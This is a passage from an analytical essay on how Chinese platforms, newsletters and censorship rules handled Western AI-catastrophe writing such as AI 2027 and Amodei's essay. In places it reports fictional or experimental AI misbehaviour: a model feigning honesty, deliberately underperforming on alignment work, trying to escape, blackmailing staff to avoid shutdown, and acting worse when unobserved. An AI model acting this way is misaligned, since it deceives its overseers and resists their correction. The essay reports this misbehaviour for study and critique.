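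Most of this discussion is about motives, but it also contains an argument about AI. A reader who commented on the study thought that the theft of model weights would strike Chinese readers as more "China bad" noise and put them off the rest. The reader added that the success of DeepSeek and of Chinese electric cars had persuaded people that China can innovate. If Chinese companies can build leading models themselves, the plot changes as well as the tone. The hopeful slowdown ending works partly because the Chinese superintelligence is weaker. An American company with an equally strong rival would have less time to stop and fix its AI. The users' objection to the insult therefore also points to a weakness in that ending, though the study doesn't show whether any of them made the connection.

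The researchers call the thread "more honest" and "unfiltered" compared with the other material. It was franker, since users discussed chip controls and competition with the United States, which several of the articles left out. But Zhihu ranks and moderates its answers, and calling for a tougher policy on Taiwan is well within what Beijing tolerates. *AI 2027* also includes a possible coup within the Communist Party and a democratic revolution, but the researchers mention no answer that discussed either.

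They also infer that users had read the English original, because the only full Chinese translation they found was machine-made and had 105 views, and because users referred to Western figures such as Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei. Some users probably had, but others could have translated the website in their browser or relied on Chinese summaries, the first of which appeared within a day. A user who had read only a summary that didn't mention China could still have picked up the complaint about anti-China bias from the answers above.

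### The two Bilibili videos

A user called 7okis, who also makes programming tutorials and videos about games, posted a walkthrough of *AI 2027* on 5 April. The video's title describes the scenario as a mind-expanding wargame. 7okis mostly translates and summarises, but also explains technical details and compares the scenario to stories by Philip K. Dick and to *Universal Paperclips*, a game in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips. 7okis ends by asking viewers whether the story makes them shudder or seems bizarre. When the researchers looked, the video had 105 views and only one viewer had commented.

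7okis keeps most of the early events that involve China but skips the protests against the Chinese government in the slowdown ending. This looks like political caution, because the rest of the summary is accurate and the protests are an obvious concern. The video also leaves out the whole race ending, in which humanity dies, but censorship probably doesn't explain that omission. 7okis tells viewers to look that ending up themselves, which someone afraid of the material would be unlikely to do. Viewers could easily find it, because the *AI 2027* website opened in China without any special software. More likely, 7okis didn't want to make an already long video longer.

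The other video is an excerpt from American podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander. An account called AI深度研究员 uploaded it with Chinese subtitles early on 6 April. It had 844 views, 34 favourites and no comments.

The excerpt is 46 minutes of a conversation that lasts about three hours. It covers the first four sections, on the scenario, the forecasts for 2025 and 2026, why language models weren't making discoveries, and whether AI could rapidly improve itself. The later sections are missing, including "Race with China" and "Misalignment". The researchers read this as an editorial choice to keep the more philosophical material and censor concerns about control, ethics and global power. They found no separate upload of the later sections on the account's page.

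An unfinished upload explains the cut better. The uploader kept one continuous stretch from the beginning. The missing sections also include one on whether superintelligence can transform science, a topic with no obvious political risk. Someone who wanted to avoid discussing China could have kept that section and cut the next one. The surviving part deals mainly with forecasting and the technical limits of language models, which are not especially philosophical topics, and the discussion of whether digital minds could be conscious is missing.

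Subtitling three hours of technical English is a lot of work, and the uploader published the first 46 minutes within days of the scenario's release. After 844 views and no comments, the uploader had little reason to continue. The researchers' check of the account is only weak evidence of censorship, because an abandoned series would look the same as a censored one. The case for censorship would be much stronger if the account usually uploads whole interviews and stopped early only with this one.

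A cautious uploader would also have had little reason to fear the "Misalignment" section, since a state newspaper has covered the same subject. *AI末日论:真实风险还是叙事陷阱?* ("AI doomerism: real risk or narrative trap?"), an article by 张佳欣 in *Science and Technology Daily*, begins by retelling the extinction ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI called Consensus-1 releases a biological weapon to make room for solar panels and robot factories, and keeps a few humans as pets. The article then sets out both the fears of AI researchers and the doubts of their critics. The section on China may have influenced the uploader, because competition with the United States could still be sensitive. But one cut removed both sections, so we can't tell from the video which of them, if either, was the problem.

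The two videos had only 949 views and one comment between them. They show how two uploaders handled the material, but almost nothing about what Bilibili's viewers think.

### The blogs and the Weibo post

The bloggers were freer to choose what to include, and their choices varied a lot. Liu Wei, who writes the blog *Let's make AGI Real*, gave the most thorough analysis in the sample. He argued that the scenario overlooks limits on energy and data, and he compared its dates with the later dates given by AI researchers, the forecasting site Metaculus and Jensen Huang. These are arguments about AI, and they are more specific than anything the study reports from Zhihu.

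Liu Wei also kept the stolen weights and the Chinese AI that betrays its creators in secret negotiations with American systems, though he called China by the nickname 东大 ("East Big"). The researchers suspect that he lives abroad, because his blog runs on WordPress, which is hard to use from inside China. His summary follows the race ending and omits the slowdown, so someone who read only the blog would take *AI 2027* for a prophecy of doom. 7okis's video does the reverse and would leave viewers thinking that humans kept control.

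The most faithful summary appeared on Juejin, a site for programmers, under the title "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article". It covered the race, the theft, Taiwan and both endings. The researchers think that calling it science fiction let the author get away with discussing sensitive subjects. That may be right, but the post had only 24 views after almost two weeks, so it may have survived because nobody noticed it. Zhihu users called the forecast science fiction to dismiss it, while the Juejin author may have used the label to get it published, so counting uses of the phrase would not reliably measure scepticism.

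On Weibo, by contrast, an account affiliated with Peking University told readers that the scenario was a serious projection, not science fiction. The post briefly mentioned that competition between the two countries makes it hard to slow down, and called for a wider discussion of what future people want.

Liu Pangpang, writing on Tencent News, called the scenario 唬人 (scaremongering) but worth reading. He said humanity's fate in it depends on solving misalignment, and he left out OpenBrain and DeepCent. His timeline keeps the line in which China "fully awakens" to AI in mid-2026, and he jokes that it has already woken up ahead of schedule, so the researchers aren't quite right to describe his version as stripped of any geopolitical context. The joke shows a mild form of the pride that some Zhihu users expressed more angrily.

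### September 2026

Searches from outside China turn up little else from either site. They return very few Zhihu threads on alignment in general, on Hinton's warnings, or on the 2026 essay about AI risk by Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic. They also return very few of the larger Bilibili explainers or subtitled lectures. Evidence about more recent reactions comes mainly from journalists and Chinese technology writers.

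Writers on these platforms had plenty of material in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%.

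Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that a very similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI drew 6.1 million in 2024. He attributes much of the difference to American anger about data centres, which had made people ready to listen, and to repetition, which makes claims seem more plausible whether they are true or false. Because the anger was American and X is blocked in China, most Chinese readers encountered the warning as foreign news.

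Chinese readers could still read what Coxon had written. *浏览破亿！Anthropic对齐负责人亲认*, from the same newsletter, 新智元 (AI Era), translated his posts at length, along with Hubinger's reply. *Anthropic研究员因担心AGI失控而辞职* (尹, 2026) even included his point that new Chinese competitors add to the pressure to compromise on safety. Lack of access to his words therefore can't explain all of the doubt about Coxon among Chinese readers.

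Some Chinese writers took up his argument on its merits. *AI十年内会杀死全人类？* (小金牙, 2026), an article from the WeChat account 字母AI, stresses that Coxon's job had been to make AI more powerful. Earlier warnings had come mostly from people who work on safety, whom the article compares to people who study the brakes rather than press the accelerator. The article then describes a paradox that could arise even if no one is lying. Each company fears that a less careful rival will get there first, so the more dangerous it thinks AI is, the more reason it has to hurry.

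Others asked who benefits from warnings about AI. The technology outlet 爱范儿 covered both sides within nine days. Its article *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026) listed warnings from seven people in the industry. It also reported that Coxon had left about two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares, and so, by his own account, no longer had a reason to inflate the company's value. *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026) then retold the claim by Kevin Bass, an American blogger, that talk of doom is a business in which the same circle of people promotes the risk and receives the money and authority for dealing with it.

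Coxon's lost shares are a good answer to the charge that he was advertising for Anthropic, but not to Bass's claim about a whole network of funders and organisations. Even if Bass is right about the money, that doesn't settle whether AI can escape control, because research on any danger, real or imaginary, needs funding and is usually done by people who think it important.

爱范儿 also makes its own argument that anxiety is pointless, because the result is the same whether or not the doomers are right. If they are right, AI will replace everyone's work, from ordinary employees to chief executives. If they are wrong and AI is a bubble, the investments and the new jobs will disappear. The argument fails because it replaces the end of the world with the end of employment. The article has just described a man who resigned because he thought people might die, and the death of the population is not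 the same result as a burst bubble.

Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026) attached three hashtags to its report *AI几年内可毁灭人类？*: one about a letter exposing the inside story at Anthropic, one about giants gambling with people's lives, and one about AI possibly destroying humanity by 2030. News outlets choose hashtags to attract attention, so these, like headlines, are better evidence of what an editor expected to spread than of what anybody believed.

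The best recent evidence from Zhihu concerns a different post, an essay about living alongside superhuman AI that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published on his WeChat blog on 13 September. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang, 2026) describes the essay and the response to it. Liu specialises in kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations efficiently on a chip, and he expected AI to write them as well as he could within six months to a year. He kept working because he thought other companies would end his career anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote.

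Liu thought society was heading for either communism or *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game in which corporations dominate a high-tech city. He cut short his description of communism because he worried the post wouldn't get past the censors, but he didn't hesitate to discuss Anthropic or the dangers of AI. He wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as grave as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. His solution was to make the best AI open and cheap for everyone.

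According to Irene Zhang, users on Zhihu and on Xiaohongshu, another Chinese social network, overwhelmingly supported him. They praised DeepSeek's "inclusive vision", dismissed Amodei's warnings as alarmist and called Anthropic "techno-fascist". She concludes that Chinese technologists, who know the American AI community better than most of their compatriots, are starting to think its warnings are motivated only by hostility to China. Amodei has helped create this impression. Alongside his warnings, he argues that democracies should stay ahead in AI and supports restricting China's access to advanced chips, a policy that harms the readers he would need to convince.

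Irene Zhang's account doesn't count the comments, and people who reply to a popular post by a DeepSeek researcher are likely to favor DeepSeek, so it isn't a fair sample of Zhihu. But it does show that two arguments from the 2025 thread, the danger of closed development and the suspicion of American motives, had merged into one. In 2025 Hu could argue for openness while also discussing alignment. The commenters Zhang quotes treat openness as a reason to trust DeepSeek and alarm about AI as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

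Liu and Coxon agree on more than those comments suggest. Both think competition pushes people to build something they fear, and neither trusts Anthropic to handle it. They disagree about what to do. Coxon wants the American companies to agree on a speed limit and thinks a temporary ban on more capable models may be necessary. A ban is easier to arrange when only a few companies can build such models. Liu wants everyone to have the most advanced AI. That would prevent a few companies from ruling over everybody else, but many more people would have to agree before anyone could stop.

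## How WeChat newsletters retell English essays on AI catastrophe

AI Era (新智元), which translated Coxon's posts in September 2026, and Synced (机器之心) are WeChat public accounts devoted to AI news. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, counts them among the best Chinese sources on Western essays about AI risk. Each has millions of followers, and mainstream websites regularly republish their articles.

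Both accounts are businesses. Newsletters of this kind earn most of their income from advertisements and sponsored articles, and they can charge more when more people open their posts. This gives them a reason to write dramatic headlines and to publish quickly, because the first account to explain a new American essay has no competition for a few hours.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025, and AI Era published an article about it in less than a day. The headline began "Doomsday timeline is here!" and gave the author's old job at OpenAI and a page count as credentials. It ended with artificial superintelligence taking over the world in 2027 and humans becoming "NPCs", the background characters in a video game. In the original, AI takes control gradually and kills humanity in 2030, and this happens in only one of the two endings. The article was calmer than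 its headline. It called some of the team's views extreme and closed with experts who found the scenario unscientific or unrealistic.

The article then appeared on Sina Finance, a large financial news site, and on The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state-owned news site. Readers there who had never subscribed to AI Era also missed anything it had left out.

### Duff's 61 sources

Calvin Duff, a British diplomat, studied this coverage during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. He collected 61 mainland Chinese sources on four English essays, all of which predict superintelligent AI within a few years. The essays are *AI 2027*, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang.

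| Essay | Main argument | Chinese sources | Likely readership | Mention US-China competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | The US should stay ahead with an AI Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | Not given |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | Not given |
| *AI 2027* | A US-China race leads to superhuman AI | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 60% |
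| *The Adolescence of Technology* | Powerful AI brings several kinds of risk, which people can still manage | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 18% |

The readership figures are rough. Most sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. WeChat caps the view counts it displays, so the estimates are least reliable for the most-read articles. Someone who reads three summaries of the same essay also counts as three readers.

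Some of the attention had little to do with safety. Chinese writers returned to *Situational Awareness* about a year after it came out because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was doing well. The main financial outlets covered all four essays, and their readers have reason to care how fast AI will improve, whether or not they worry about controlling it.

Duff found little state-affiliated coverage. The Paper picked up two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*. His list doesn't include the *Science and Technology Daily* article that retold the extinction ending of *AI 2027*, so he either finished before it appeared or missed it. He doesn't explain how he searched or say whether anyone else checked his classifications of the articles.

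His most striking figure is that 85% of the sources were neutral, meaning that they took no position on the essay's argument. He describes the overall pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement", but the figure is better evidence that the engagement was serious than that it was sympathetic. A newsletter that needs readers would publish much the same summary whether its editor believed the essay or thought it was nonsense, and many people who think an essay is nonsense won't summarise it.

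Duff's best examples of sympathy are not neutral. AI Era called Amodei "gentle and elegant", and a Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing where to eat while the front of their car is already over a cliff. But since 85% of the 61 sources were neutral, only about nine took a side. All four essays treat China as a rival, which gave Chinese outlets an easy excuse to attack them, but very few did.

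Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, almost always in passing. Duff treats the omissions as evidence that writers deliberately removed China. For Amodei's essay, the percentage alone isn't enough to establish this. The essay covers five kinds of risk, from AI that disobeys people to mass unemployment, and discusses China mainly under one of them, so a thousand-word summary could omit China simply for lack of space. *AI 2027* is much harder to retell without China, so the 40% of sources that did so are better evidence. Comparing a Chinese version with its original provides the best evidence.

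### AI Era's timeline of *AI 2027*

AI Era opened its article with a timeline of the scenario. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* translates that timeline in full. The table compares it with the 17 dated chapters of *AI 2027* up to the end of 2027. From November 2027, the chapters are from the ending in which humanity dies.

| Date | Original | AI Era |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | The first AI agents are impressive but unreliable | Missing |
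| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds the biggest data centres ever, to beat China and its American rivals | The most expensive AI yet arrives, with computing power of 10^27 operations |
| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster | Programming becomes automatic |
| Mid-2026 | China starts to nationalise its AI research | Missing |
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs and creates others | AI replaces some jobs |
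| January 2027 | The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to escape and copy itself | Missing |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | Missing |
| March 2027 | New algorithms lead to Agent-3, a superhuman programmer | New algorithms lead to Agent-2 |
| April 2027 | The safety team can't tell whether Agent-3 has become honest or better at lying | Missing |
| May 2027 | The US government tightens security at OpenBrain | Missing |
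| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute usefully | AI learns to improve itself and catches up with human researchers |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI | AGI arrives |
| August 2027 | Both governments prepare for an arms race, and China's approaches about a treaty fail | Missing |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses human researchers and turns out to be working against them | Agent-4 surpasses human researchers |
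| October 2027 | The public learns of the danger, but a committee votes 6–4 to go on using Agent-4 | Missing |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4, and the US rejects a pause that China wants | Missing |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 gains influence in government, in probably the last month when people could have kept control | Agent-5 consolidates its power, and people have a few months left to control their future |

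AI Era left out nine of the 17 chapters. Three of the nine are mainly about China or the arms race, and the researchers who translated the timeline focus on those. But AI Era also dropped the April chapter on alignment and the October chapter on government oversight. It kept the September chapter but removed its most important event.

In the original, Agent-4 turns against its makers because of how they trained it. They rewarded it for succeeding at difficult tasks but could check its honesty in only a few areas, so it learned to appear honest. They catch it when they add random noise to copies of Agent-4 and the copies get *better* at some alignment research, as though the noise had disrupted an effort to do the work badly. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but company leaders hesitate because DeepCent, the Chinese company, is only two months behind.

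Almost none of this is in AI Era's timeline, where AI gets steadily more capable until people are about to lose control of it. The timeline keeps the warning, but a reader would not learn from it why the AI disobeys, how anyone could notice, or why nobody stops it. The rest of the article adds detail that may partly explain the first two. It can't properly explain why nobody stops the AI without mentioning the Chinese rival, because fear of that rival is the main argument for carrying on.

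Removing China from the scenario also removed some passages that Chinese readers might have liked. In the scenario's November 2027, Chinese safety researchers persuade their country's leader that AI may be misaligned. He is frightened and offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the American president refuses because the United States is winning. A reader who complained on Zhihu that the scenario was hostile to China could have found some counterevidence in these passages.

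### Tracing copies

Several Chinese writers gave the length of *AI 2027* as 76 pages instead of 71, an error that probably came from AI Era's article. A shared mistake suggests copying, while shared facts could simply come from reading the original. The Yumiok post, which also left out China, repeated the number two days after AI Era and chose similar milestones, ending with Agent-5 consolidating its power. Its author very probably used AI Era's article or a copy of it.

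The page count would be weaker evidence on its own. It was in AI Era's headline, so anyone who had seen a link could repeat it without opening the article. Someone who saved the website as a PDF might also get a different count from the official one.

AI Era's timeline has Agent-2 appear in March 2027, but in the original, Agent-2 is in training by January and Agent-3 appears in March. A later summary that repeats the March date for Agent-2 probably goes back to AI Era.

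The same method can show that a writer had another source. Liu Wei wrongly wrote on his blog that DeepCent was founded in mid-2026, which he can't have got from a timeline that doesn't mention DeepCent. Liu Pangpang listed the unreliable agents of mid-2025 and China's awakening a year later, both of which AI Era had left out.

This affects how to count omissions. If five sites carry AI Era's timeline, one editorial team decided to leave out China, and the other four may not have known that anything was missing. Duff calls his 61 items "primary sources", which suggests that he excluded straightforward reposts, but he could still have counted a rewritten summary like Yumiok's as a separate item.

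### What happened to Amodei's essay

Amodei published his essay of about 20,000 words on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, 2026). AI Era published a summary the next day that compared the power AI will give humanity to a sword of Damocles. Duff considers the summary faithful to the essay.

Other Chinese versions made changes ranging from slight to drastic. The account 硅星GenAI wrote in general terms about people misusing AI to seize power and left out Amodei's mention of the Chinese government. A headhunting firm translated the passage but replaced "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) with "large state entities". Readers of either version would still learn that a government might use AI to dominate people, and could guess which one Amodei meant.

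The most revealing version comes from Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), a large financial news provider. On 29 January it published what it called a full translation, titled *Human civilization faces the most severe test! Anthropic CEO warns* (2026). Judging by the English version on the investment site Longport, Wallstreetcn left out much more than the paragraph on the Communist Party, which Duff reports was the only omission. The Longport version may have changed some of the wording, but it is unlikely to have dropped whole items from lists.

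In the section on seizing power, Amodei ranks the groups he fears most. The Communist Party comes first, because China combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and high-tech surveillance. Democracies with advanced AI come second. Wallstreetcn deleted the first item but kept the sentence that introduces the list as "in order of severity". Its readers will therefore think Amodei considers democracies the greatest danger.

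He also lists four tools that a dictatorship could use: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. The translation leaves out the item on surveillance, which mentions the Party. A careful reader could tell from the translation alone that something had been cut, because the item on strategic advice still refers to the three tools before it, when only two are left, and a later passage discusses surveillance as though it were on the list.

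The translation also omits a sentence from the passage on chips, in which Amodei wrote that nobody should sell chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Party. It goes straight to the arguments people make for "this sale" without naming the buyer. It isn't difficult to work out who is buying, because a few lines later the translation keeps his statements that China is years behind in producing advanced chips and that there is no reason to help its AI industry catch up.

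Amodei asks for a strong norm against "AI-enabled totalitarianism", but the English version of the translation has "the centralized abuse of AI". The Chinese words for totalitarian power (极权) and centralised power (集权) are both pronounced jíquán, so the translator may have chosen the milder word deliberately or typed it by mistake.

Wallstreetcn's version of this section omits every passage that names the Communist Party but keeps much of the politics. It keeps Amodei's view that democracies should use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from the inside, the example of Taiwan as a democracy under attack, and even his suggestion that dictatorship may become an unacceptable form of government once AI is powerful enough. Whoever made the cuts seems to have searched for the Party's name and paid less attention to the argument.

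The translation gives far more space to the danger that AI itself will escape control. It describes the experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's AI, learned that it would be shut down and sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible. It also explains why testing might not catch a dangerous system. Claude could sometimes tell that it was being tested, and it behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe it wasn't. The translation also includes Amodei's objections to the people he calls doomers, such as his argument that nobody can prove from theory alone that AI will seek power. A Chinese reader could learn much more about alignment from the translation than from AI Era's timeline.

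Amodei wants to deny chips to autocracies partly so that democracies can build AI more slowly and carefully. The translation also keeps this link between safety and competition, but it names no rival, referring only to "authoritarian countries".

### Coverage since May 2026

The versions published up to May 2026 generally kept warnings that people could lose control of AI, though sometimes without the explanation. They usually removed references to China as an adversary or made them vaguer. Yet Chinese outlets were willing to mention international politics in other forms. In April 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on existential risk with the Chinese academics Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. A commentary that ran on several Chinese sites presented China as a possible partner, stressing Sanders's fears and his proposal for a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements.

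The reporting on Coxon's resignation in September 2026 fits the first half of the pattern well, since his warnings reached Chinese readers at length and in headlines. The second half is harder to judge. One report kept his remark about new Chinese competitors, which AI Era's editors would presumably have cut from *AI 2027*. But his posts contained little for an editor to remove, because the remark doesn't accuse Chinese companies of stealing anything or their government of planning to dominate the world, and Coxon aimed most of his anger at American companies.

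## The rules on what may be published and how they are enforced

The CAC's published rules for social media don't specifically address forecasts about AI, so anyone publishing one in China has to work out how the rules about news, rumours, names and labels apply. If they get it wrong, the author, the account and the platform can all be penalised.

### News, names and sources

The main rules for WeChat's public accounts date from February 2021. According to China Media Project, Article 18 forbids these accounts to gather and publish news, which the state reserves for media it has licensed. The restriction is aimed mainly at current affairs, such as politics and the economy, and a resignation at an American AI company might or might not count. Technology newsletters report such events every day, so officials evidently tolerate it, but they could stop tolerating it without changing the rule.

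Article 18 also bans using sudden events to stir up extreme emotions, distorting facts, and misleading the public. None of these phrases has a clear limit. Article 16 makes whoever runs an account responsible for everything on it and requires checks at each stage, from choosing a topic to managing the comments. An editor who asks whether a passage is safe to print is therefore doing what the rules require, even if nobody in government has an opinion about the article.

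Account owners must also follow each platform's own rules, which China Media Project describes as already adapted to the Party's demands. Platforms may not tell writers which rule a post has broken. In 2025, Bilibili and the short-video app Douyin removed several video bloggers for "content violations" without further details, according to Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online*.

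In July 2023 the CAC added a notice on self-media (自媒体, zìméitǐ), its term for publishers that the government neither runs nor approves. Caixin's *China Strengthens Rules for ‘Self’ Media* (2023) reports that these publishers must clearly identify their sources when they write about current affairs or public policy, and that platforms have the main responsibility for enforcing this. The rule is easy to follow when retelling a foreign essay, because the writer can attribute an alarming claim to Amodei rather than having to defend it alone. This may be one reason so many of Duff's 61 sources summarised the American essays without taking a position.

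Platforms already required a real name to register, but they didn't necessarily show it to readers. In October 2023 several platforms, including WeChat, told their most popular creators to display the name on their identity card or business licence, according to Caixin's *Social Media Platforms Tell Popular Influencers to Show Real Names* (2023). China Media Project's *The Tyranny of Full Openness* (2023) describes fears that owners would close their accounts or censor themselves to avoid harassment. Displaying a name is a much greater risk for an engineer who writes about an employer's safety practices than for a company newsletter, though the rule affects only engineers with a large following.

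Spreading a false rumour can also lead to arrest. 张 (2026) sets out the penalties in *公安部网安局公布使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言10起典型案例*. Police can detain someone for five to ten days for deliberately spreading rumours or falsely reporting a danger, epidemic, disaster or crime. If the false report seriously disrupts public order, a court can impose up to three years in prison, or three to seven years when the consequences are serious. In November 2026 the police publicised ten cases involving AI. All ten users had faked an event, a document or an identity, and none had made a prediction about AI. One had made a video of a glass bridge collapsing in Zhangjiajie, and another had invented a norovirus outbreak in four provinces.

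### Labels

Platforms must check whether a file's metadata marks it as AI-generated and whether the user has declared it, according to IPTC's *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements*. Since May 2026, anyone who uploads a short video must also choose one of six options: fictional or dramatised content, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted content, personal opinion, or no label needed. When the state broadcaster CCTV tested 12 platforms in June, ten made users choose, including Bilibili, but JD.com and Baidu's publishing service still let them post without a label.

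By July, platforms had removed more than 241,000 short videos for breaking the labelling rules and corrected or added labels about 1.28 million times, according to a CAC notice. The cases it lists are melodramas presented as real events, such as a single father delivering food with his child or a couple quarrelling over a bride price.

Under these rules, a video needs the AI label if someone used AI to generate it, whatever its subject, so a filmed lecture predicting that AI will kill everyone doesn't need one. Articles about AI can also be AI-generated. In October 2026, Sina Finance carried *AI巨头把监管讨论搞成道德恐慌，媒体咋看这事？* (2026), which complained that talk of existential threats had turned the American debate on regulation into a moral panic, and disclosed in a note at the end that AI had written it.

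In September 2026, the CAC announced a two-month campaign against fake identities in short videos and warned platforms not to use labels such as "fictional" or "personal opinion" to get around other content rules. The Juejin author who presented *AI 2027* as science fiction did so in text a year earlier, but the same approach would give a Bilibili video little protection now.

### "Negative emotions"

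On 22 September 2025 the CAC began a two-month Qinglang campaign against "maliciously inciting negative emotions" (恶意挑动负面情绪). Inspectors were to look at trending topics, recommendations, comments and bullet comments, according to Newsgd's *China's cyberspace regulator launches campaign targeting malicious incitement of negative sentiments*. *Beijing's War on 'Negative Energy'* (Shijie Wang, 2025) gives the Chinese names of the campaign's four categories.

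| Category | Examples from the announcement |
|---|---|
| Inciting extreme group antagonism (挑动群体极端对立) | Stigmatising people by region or gender; urging fans to attack others |
| Promoting fear and anxiety (宣扬恐慌焦虑) | Invented disasters; rumours sold as "insider information"; conspiracy theories; fake experts who sell courses by making people anxious about jobs |
| Stoking online violence and hostility (挑起网络暴力戾气) | Bloody footage; animal abuse; AI images that glamorise violence |
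| Excessively amplifying pessimism (过度渲染消极悲观) | "Hard work is useless"; "education is useless"; exaggerating isolated bad cases; gloomy memes |

Nearly all the examples under "promoting fear and anxiety" involve lying or fraud, though the phrase sounds broad enough to cover any article about human extinction. The category on pessimism goes further because it covers opinions that someone can hold sincerely, and perhaps with good reasons, such as the belief that education is useless.

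The wording therefore puts posts about jobs at greater risk than posts about extinction. An essay arguing that AI has made university degrees worthless closely resembles a listed example. But enforcement does not follow the wording closely. The phrase "AI anxiety" was trending on WeChat less than a year later, and Yang Rui's essay on schools and AI was widely read there.

Platforms acted against four famous influencers within a week, according to Global Voices:

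- Hu Chenfeng made videos about the cost of living and divided people into "Apple" and "Android" classes.
- Zhang Xuefeng advised students on which degrees lead to jobs.
- Lan Zhanfei, a former gaming streamer, made travel videos about his life as a bachelor.
- Fangzhang was known for picking fights with other influencers.

Hu, Zhang and Lan were not known for talking about AI. The authorities gave no reasons for acting against them, so the explanations in the press are guesses. Shijie Wang thinks Zhang's remarks about graduate unemployment were probably the main cause. Index on Censorship's *China is punishing online influencers for spreading doom and gloom* (2025) adds another possible cause, a leaked video in which Zhang promised 100 million yuan towards an invasion of Taiwan.

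The accounts also differ on how Zhang was restricted. Global Voices and Shijie Wang report a ban across platforms, while Index on Censorship describes a temporary limit on gaining new followers. The restrictions ended in October. In his first livestream afterwards, Zhang told viewers that every university subject had great potential. Lan also returned, but Hu had not by the end of the year.

Zhang's case is the most relevant to AI because so many Chinese worries about AI concern graduate jobs. After seeing an adviser with 65 million followers change his message so completely, a writer might well soften an article on automation. The case would be a much less useful guide for someone writing about misaligned superintelligence.

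Platforms had their own reasons to be strict. Reuters' *China cracks down on online content inciting hostility, pessimism* reports that the campaign followed penalties against Kuaishou, Weibo and Xiaohongshu for content violations. China Media Project argues that such campaigns are meant to create fear, since editors who don't know where the limit is will hesitate and nervous platforms will delete more. Shijie Wang also reports that platforms responded to the vague criteria by restricting or deleting posts indiscriminately. A harmless post about AI could easily be restricted or deleted this way, and its author might never learn why.

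### The 2026 campaigns

A month-long campaign for the Spring Festival of 2026 again targeted negative emotions, including "marriage fears" and "childbearing anxiety", as Jiang (2026) reported in *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*. It also covered low-quality material mass-produced with AI. From then on, most of the large penalties concerned AI-generated or mislabelled content.

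The largest of these drives began on 30 April and was due to last four months. It targeted disinformation, violations of children's rights, distorted versions of classic works and "digital swill" (数字泔水), meaning low-grade AI output, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). Officials also checked whether companies had registered their AI models and reviewed them for 安全.

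Three days later, the CAC announced penalties against more than 98,000 self-media accounts. *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing* (Li, 2026) lists the violations as missing sources, missing AI labels and unmarked fiction. Examples included AI videos of dogs cooking and of primates protecting their young from crocodiles. Some accounts had failed to give sources for news or public policy, which could include news about AI, but none of the published examples involves AI news.

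The table also draws on TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026), 新华社's *整治AI应用乱象 专项行动已处置账号2.6万余个* (2026) and, for the second phase of the April campaign, the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026).

| Announced in 2026 | Target | Accounts penalised | Other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Unlabelled AI content | 13,421 | Over 543,000 items removed |
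| May | Missing sources and labels | Over 98,000 | Not given |
| July | April campaign, first phase | Over 26,000 | Over 6 million items removed; action against 14,000 AI products |
| July | Unlabelled fictional videos | Over 21,000 | Over 241,000 videos removed |
| September | April campaign, second phase | 49,000 | Action against 5.6 million posts and 2,400 apps |

These totals may overlap, so adding them would probably count some accounts twice. They also leave out the severity of each penalty, which could range from a short posting ban to permanent closure.

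The distinction between content made with AI and opinions about AI is useful, but the CAC does not always keep to it. Its definition of digital swill includes "harmful values", which an inspector can judge only from the message. A website that used AI to produce hundreds of articles on the end of humanity might be targeted for both its method and its message. A person who wrote one such article without AI would not be among the campaign's main targets.

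When the CAC wants to suppress particular frightening claims, it names them. In November 2026 it began a two-month campaign against health rumours that create "anxiety and panic", such as the claims that blood-pressure medicine makes blood vessels brittle and that heated MSG is poisonous. The announcement covers the use of AI to produce such rumours, but not claims that AI itself is dangerous.

### Posts about AI catastrophe

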